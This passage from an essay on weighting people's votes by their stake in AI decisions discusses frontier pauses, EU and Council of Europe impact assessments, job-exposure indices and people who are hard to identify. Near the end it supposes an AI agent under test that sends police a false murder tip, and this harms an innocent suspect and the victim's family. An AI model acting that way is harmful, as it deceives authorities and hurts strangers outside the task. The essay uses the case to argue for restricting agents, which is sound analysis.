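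The example assumes that the other companies don't change what they do. In practice, they might hire the first company's researchers and win its customers. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a company that pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. In that case, nobody outside the company would have much of a stake in its decision, even though everyone would have a great deal at stake in what the industry does.

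A company could even make the world more dangerous by stopping. Amodei founded Anthropic partly on the theory that a careful company could reduce the overall risk by encouraging others to copy its precautions. Suppose the careful company stopped, the remaining four became less careful, and the risk from each rose from 2 to 2.6 per cent. The total risk would then be slightly higher than with all five companies, and Maya would lose about 0.3 years. This argument is convenient for a company that wants to continue, so it would be better for someone else to estimate the effect.

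One country's decision can also slow companies elsewhere. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less capable models to learn from and less advanced technology to steal. If this is right, people have more at stake in American rules than they would if Chinese companies carried on at the same speed.

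Many people who work on frontier AI want someone to be able to decide whether the whole industry should slow down. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies note that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the United States government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. Amodei opposes a complete halt, but he also wants legislation that would cover all frontier companies. Without such rules, a company can decide only whether to slow down by itself, so even if it gave everyone in the world a vote weighted perfectly by stake, they could not vote on whether the whole industry should slow down.

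## Stakes in the decision to deploy an AI system

Once a company has developed a frontier AI model, other organisations decide what to use it for. A city might use it to assess claims for housing benefit, and a law firm might use it to draft contracts. The people affected by such a decision are usually easier to identify than those affected by the model's development, because the system has a definite purpose and the organisation may already have a list of the people involved. Governments and standards bodies have published methods for working out whom an AI system may harm and how badly. These methods do not allocate votes, but weighting votes on a deployment by stake would require much the same information.

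### Three kinds of impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use certain AI systems. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, offers a voluntary method for assessing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law in its *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026). ISO (2025) recommends ISO/IEC 42005, a voluntary international standard, to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI.

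| | Article 27 | HUDERIA | ISO/IEC 42005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it scores | nothing, since a description is enough | the severity and probability of each harm | benefits and harms, on scales the organisation sets |
| For whom | categories of people and groups | each affected group | individuals, groups and society |
| Frontier models | only some systems built on them | yes, if a company chooses to use it | yes, if a company chooses to use it |

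Article 27 covers only systems that the AI Act classifies as high-risk because of their purpose, in fields that include employment, education, migration and access to essential services, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. It doesn't cover AI built into products such as medical devices. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, the duty to do an assessment falls on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or price their life or health insurance. A city that uses AI to evaluate benefit claims would have to do an assessment, but a supermarket that uses AI to sort job applications normally wouldn't.

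The city would have to describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, what specific risks of harm they face, and what the city will do if harm occurs. It wouldn't have to say how large the risks are or who would benefit.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The regulation also lets organisations reuse parts of their existing data protection assessments. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint analysis by nine civil society groups, accepts that this can avoid duplication but warns that organisations may consider only risks to personal data. The city could then overlook claimants who can't get a human to reconsider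 a refusal, and caseworkers who lose their jobs.

A company that builds a system for one of the high-risk fields can also decide that the system poses no significant risk, and then nobody has to assess it under Article 27. The company must still enter the system in a public database, but EDRi points out that the company no longer has to publish its reasons there. People with a large stake in the system may therefore find it hard to challenge the company's decision.

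Releasing a frontier model doesn't trigger an assessment under Article 27. The European Commission enforces the AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models. If the city's system runs on a frontier model, Article 27 requires the city, but not the company that made the model, to consider the city's claimants.

HUDERIA goes further because it covers the whole life of a system, including its design. A team that uses it lists the possible harms, then judges how serious, lasting, reversible and likely each harm would be for each affected group, and how many people it would affect. The Council of Europe lets the team decide how to combine these judgements and whether to use numbers. A frontier company could apply the method to a model before releasing it. But the assessment starts from the system's purpose, sector and setting of use, and a general-purpose model has too many of these to list.

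ISO/IEC 42005 gives benefits more attention. Its final draft, which ISO (2025) put to a vote in February 2025, has a section on benefits and harms and an annex that classifies both. It also distinguishes people whom a system affects directly from other interested parties. But each organisation sets its own impact scales, so a score of 4 from one may not mean the same as a 4 from another. This matters a great deal for comparing stakes across several deployments, though little when a single city assesses a single system.

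### A scale for harms

HUDERIA's idea of severity comes partly from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), which cover how companies can avoid violating people's rights. Severity has three parts: scale (how serious the harm is), scope (how many people it affects) and remediability (how far those people can be restored to their situation before the harm). A company that can't address every harm at once can use these to decide which to address first.

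This is sensible for setting priorities, but it doesn't measure anyone's stake. Suppose the city expects its housing benefit system to have these effects:

| Effect | People | Effect on each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose their benefit by mistake, and then their home | 20 | −9 | −180 |
| Have to send in their documents twice | 5,000 | −0.1 | −500 |
| Get their money a month sooner | 1,000 | +2 | +2,000 |

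Losing a home is worse in scale than having to post a form again, but the paperwork is worse in scope because it affects more people. If the city multiplies scale by scope, the paperwork ranks first, by 500 to 180. But scope isn't part of a tenant's stake, because she loses just as much when she loses her home whether 20 people lose theirs or 2,000 do. If the city used this product as a voting weight, each person who lost a home would get 180 votes and each person who had to post a form again would get 500. The city should account for the number of people only when it adds up the votes.

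The other two parts belong in a stake. An autonomy measure counts how much of a loss something else can make up for, which is close to remediability. Remediability also varies from person to person. The Council of Europe notes that marginalised people often find it harder to recover from the same harm. A mistaken refusal, for example, is much worse for a tenant without savings than for one who can borrow the rent from her parents. HUDERIA can record this difference between groups, but not between two people in the same group.

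Severity also leaves out benefits. If only harms counted, there would be 680 points at stake against the system and none for it, although the people who would get their money sooner have 2,000 points at stake. HUDERIA asks teams to note positive effects and to consider early on whether a system's benefits outweigh its risks, but its scores cover only harms.

Listing only harms makes sense if the aim is to protect rights. Faster payments to 1,000 people don't make it acceptable to evict 20 others by mistake, and a right to have a human check every refusal would protect those 20 better than extra votes. But voting weights based on a list of harms would give no votes to people who stand to gain, and would make almost any new system look like a bad idea.

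HUDERIA's scores come closest to an interest measure, because a list of human rights works much like a list of generic interests. HUDERIA also covers damage to democracy and the rule of law, which is harder to divide into individual stakes. If officials can no longer explain their decisions to a court, everyone in the city may lose something, including people who never claim a benefit.

### Whom developers ask

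An assessment could still miss much of what matters to people if nobody asks them. Official guidance often tells developers to involve the people their systems affect. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) compared this guidance with what developers do. They analysed 56 documents from 29 organisations, none of them private companies, then surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. Survey participants answered most questions about one system they had worked on, which made it harder to describe good intentions instead of actual practice.

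Of the 29 organisations, 26 recommended involving people partly to shift power over decisions towards those the systems affect. Only 11 per cent of the survey participants gave this as a reason for involving people. They more often wanted to understand what users or customers needed (58 per cent) or to make the system easier to use (48 per cent).

| Group | Participants who said their system affected it | Participants who involved it |
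|---|---|---|
| People affected who don't use the system | 32 per cent | 11 per cent |
| The general public | 28 per cent | 4 per cent |

Kallina and colleagues also tested whether developers were more likely to involve a group when they expected their system to affect it, and found no significant difference. This is weak evidence, because 4 per cent of 130 is only about five people, too few to detect anything but a large difference. Most participants also came from a paid online panel that couldn't be filtered for AI workers, so the researchers had to rely on what people said about their own experience. But the gaps in the table are wide, and the interviews are consistent with them. Eight of the ten interviewees said that outsiders mostly came in late, when there was already something to show them, and none had worked out a system's objectives together with the people who would use it or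 be affected by it.

The first column is fairly encouraging for measuring stakes. Many developers can name groups outside their company that their system affects, so a rough list may take little work to make, though developers don't do much with this information. They probably shouldn't set the voting weights, however. In the survey, the people who most often decided whom to involve were the development team, senior executives and the company's lawyers, all of whom may have an interest in finding that a system they want to launch affects very few people.

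### Jobs

Jobs are probably the stake in AI that researchers have measured best. Many researchers use exposure indices, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could help with or take over. For a widely used index, Eloundou and colleagues (2024) rated whether a language model could let a worker do each of an occupation's tasks at least twice as fast. A task counts fully if the model alone could provide that speedup, and half if it would need extra software. The ratings are for models about as capable as GPT-4, so they probably understate exposure to current models.

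Exposure doesn't tell us whether a worker will gain or lose. A translator who works twice as fast might earn more, or her agency might need half as many translators. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, therefore add a second index, of how well workers could cope if they did lose their jobs. For each of 356 occupations, which cover 95.9 per cent of the American workforce, they combine four facts:

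- how much money workers have that they could quickly spend
- how similar their skills are to those that other jobs require, especially growing ones
- how densely packed with jobs the places where they live are
- how many of them are 55 or older, which counts against the occupation

They weight the four equally and rank the occupations by the result. A score of 14 means that the average worker in the occupation is better placed than 14 per cent of American workers.

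| Occupation | Workers | Exposure (per cent) | Adaptive capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 1.7 million | 59 | 14 |
| Interviewers who check eligibility for benefits | 156,000 | 59 | 18 |
| Interpreters and translators | 53,000 | 82 | 29 |
| Web developers | 79,000 | 64 | 97 |
| Marketing managers | 385,000 | 60 | 100 |

Secretaries and marketing managers have almost the same exposure but are at opposite ends of the index of capacity to adapt. Workers with more exposure tend to have more capacity (the correlation is about 0.5). Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2 per cent of the workforce, are in the bottom quarter for capacity, and most of them do clerical work. An official who measured stakes by exposure alone would conclude that web developers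 have slightly more to lose than secretaries, which is very probably wrong.

Exposure is best treated as a rough interest measure that covers only one interest, livelihood. It estimates how much of a person's livelihood AI might affect, for better or worse. Adaptive capacity is closer to a welfare measure, because Manning and Aguirre want to know how much losing a job would harm someone overall. They chose its components from studies of what happened to people who had lost their jobs. In one of these studies, workers aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find new work than those aged 35 to 44.

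Neither index measures autonomy. Each gives two translators the same score, even if one has built her life around translating a poet she loves and the other would be just as happy in an office job.

The two indices can sort occupations into broad groups but can't supply voting weights, because adaptive capacity is only a ranking. It places a web developer above a secretary without measuring the gap between them. Manning and Aguirre shade the dots on a chart by multiplying exposure by the shortfall in capacity and taking the square root, which gives a secretary a score about five times a web developer's. Without the square root, it would be about 26 times, and the evidence doesn't show which ratio is right. Either formula would also give a marketing manager at the top of the ranking a stake of zero, even though losing her job would harm her.

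They also describe occupations, so they miss differences between people in the same job. Some secretaries have rich spouses, and some web developers are in debt. People in jobs with little exposure can have a stake too. If thousands of clerks lost their jobs and moved into child care, as Manning and Aguirre suggest they might, child care workers could face more competition even though AI can't do much of their work.

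A person's location would be a worse proxy for their stakes than their occupation. In 90 per cent of American metropolitan and small urban areas, between 3.1 and 5.2 per cent of workers are in the group with high exposure and low capacity. The shares are highest in college towns and state capitals, which employ many administrators, but even there nearly everyone is outside that group. If Laramie, Wyoming, were given extra votes on AI, most of them would therefore go to people who don't have the high stakes that the votes are meant to reflect.

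### People whom nobody can list

The adaptive capacity index treats older workers as less able to recover from losing a job, but the first people to lose out may be young. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) matched exposure to payroll records and found that employment had fallen more for young workers in occupations with high exposure, but not in those with low exposure. This doesn't contradict the index, because the index measures how hard it would be to recover from losing a job, while many young people may never be hired.

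Unlike an office clerk who loses her job, someone an employer would have hired as a clerk if it hadn't bought an AI system doesn't know that she has lost anything.

Suppose a firm usually takes on ten trainees a year from 100 equally good graduates. It deploys an AI system and advertises only six posts. Each graduate's chance of a post falls from 10 to 6 per cent, so if a post is worth 50 points, each has 2 points at stake and together they have 200. Afterwards, four people have lost 50 points each, but nobody can say which four. Even if the firm could work out whom it would have picked, those people may have taken other jobs that would otherwise have gone to someone else.

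The county learned afterwards who had died because of the unsafe water pipe, but here no one ever learns who the victims are, so the firm could not compensate them individually. The graduates still have an ex ante stake, though, and they are easy to describe as a group. A union or an association of graduates could speak for all 100 of them, much as the association of older Swiss women did for its members in court.

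An AI system can also affect people who have no connection to the company testing it. Suppose a company tests an AI agent with open internet access, and the agent sends a police website a false tip about an unsolved murder in a distant city. Detectives who believed the tip might question an innocent person or give the victim's family false hope.

No sensible list of the people affected by the company's tests would have included that family. They would be fairly easy to find afterwards, because the police would know which case the tip was about. So we can assess the family's stake only afterwards, and the missing trainees' stake only beforehand and only as a group. A longer questionnaire wouldn't help much with either problem.

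### Where rough classes of stake would work

The city's housing benefit system is a good candidate for votes weighted by a few broad classes of stake. The city knows who claims housing benefit and who handles the claims, so it could put both groups in a high class and other residents in a low one. The caseworkers belong in the high class if they are like the American interviewers in the table, who have high exposure and little capacity to adapt. Suppose the city has 5,000 claimants, 100 caseworkers and 94,900 other residents, and gives people in the high class 50 votes each and everyone else one. If the claimants and caseworkers all oppose the system and everyone else supports it, the opponents win by 255,000 votes to 94,900. They would still win with 19 votes each, so the city wouldn't need a precise estimate of their stakes. Even in less convenient cases, rough weights can limit how bad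 the outcome is.

An Article 27 assessment would list the groups for such a vote, and HUDERIA would add some idea of how badly the system might affect each. The city would have to add the benefits, leave scope out of the individual weights, and assign the scoring to someone outside the department that wants the system. It would also have to accept that some claimants have much more at stake than others in the same class. That seems tolerable as long as a separate right to appeal protects the few who could lose their homes.

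Other deployments fit less well:

| Decision | Whom one could list beforehand | Use for broad classes |
|---|---|---|
| A city assesses benefit claims with AI | claimants and caseworkers | voting weights |
| A firm gives its clerical work to AI | current staff, but future applicants only as a group | votes for staff, a representative for applicants |
| A company releases a general-purpose model | almost everyone, with unknown uses | seats in a consultation |
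| A company lets an AI agent act on the open internet | users, but not the strangers it may affect | very little |

The job exposure indices could help to choose whom to consult about releasing a frontier model. A panel could reserve extra seats for clerical workers, whom a random sample of the public might barely include, and allocating seats requires only a rough ranking of stakes. But the indices cover only effects on a person's job. A clerk may also use the model for medical advice or receive a fraudulent email written with it, and no instrument combines all these effects. If the release also carries a risk of catastrophe, nearly everyone belongs in the high-stakes class, so the classes do little to distinguish people.

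When an agent can act on the open internet, restricting what it can do makes more sense than looking for the people who should have a say. If the company in the example cut its agent off from the live internet during tests, it would protect the murder victim's family without needing to know the family exists.
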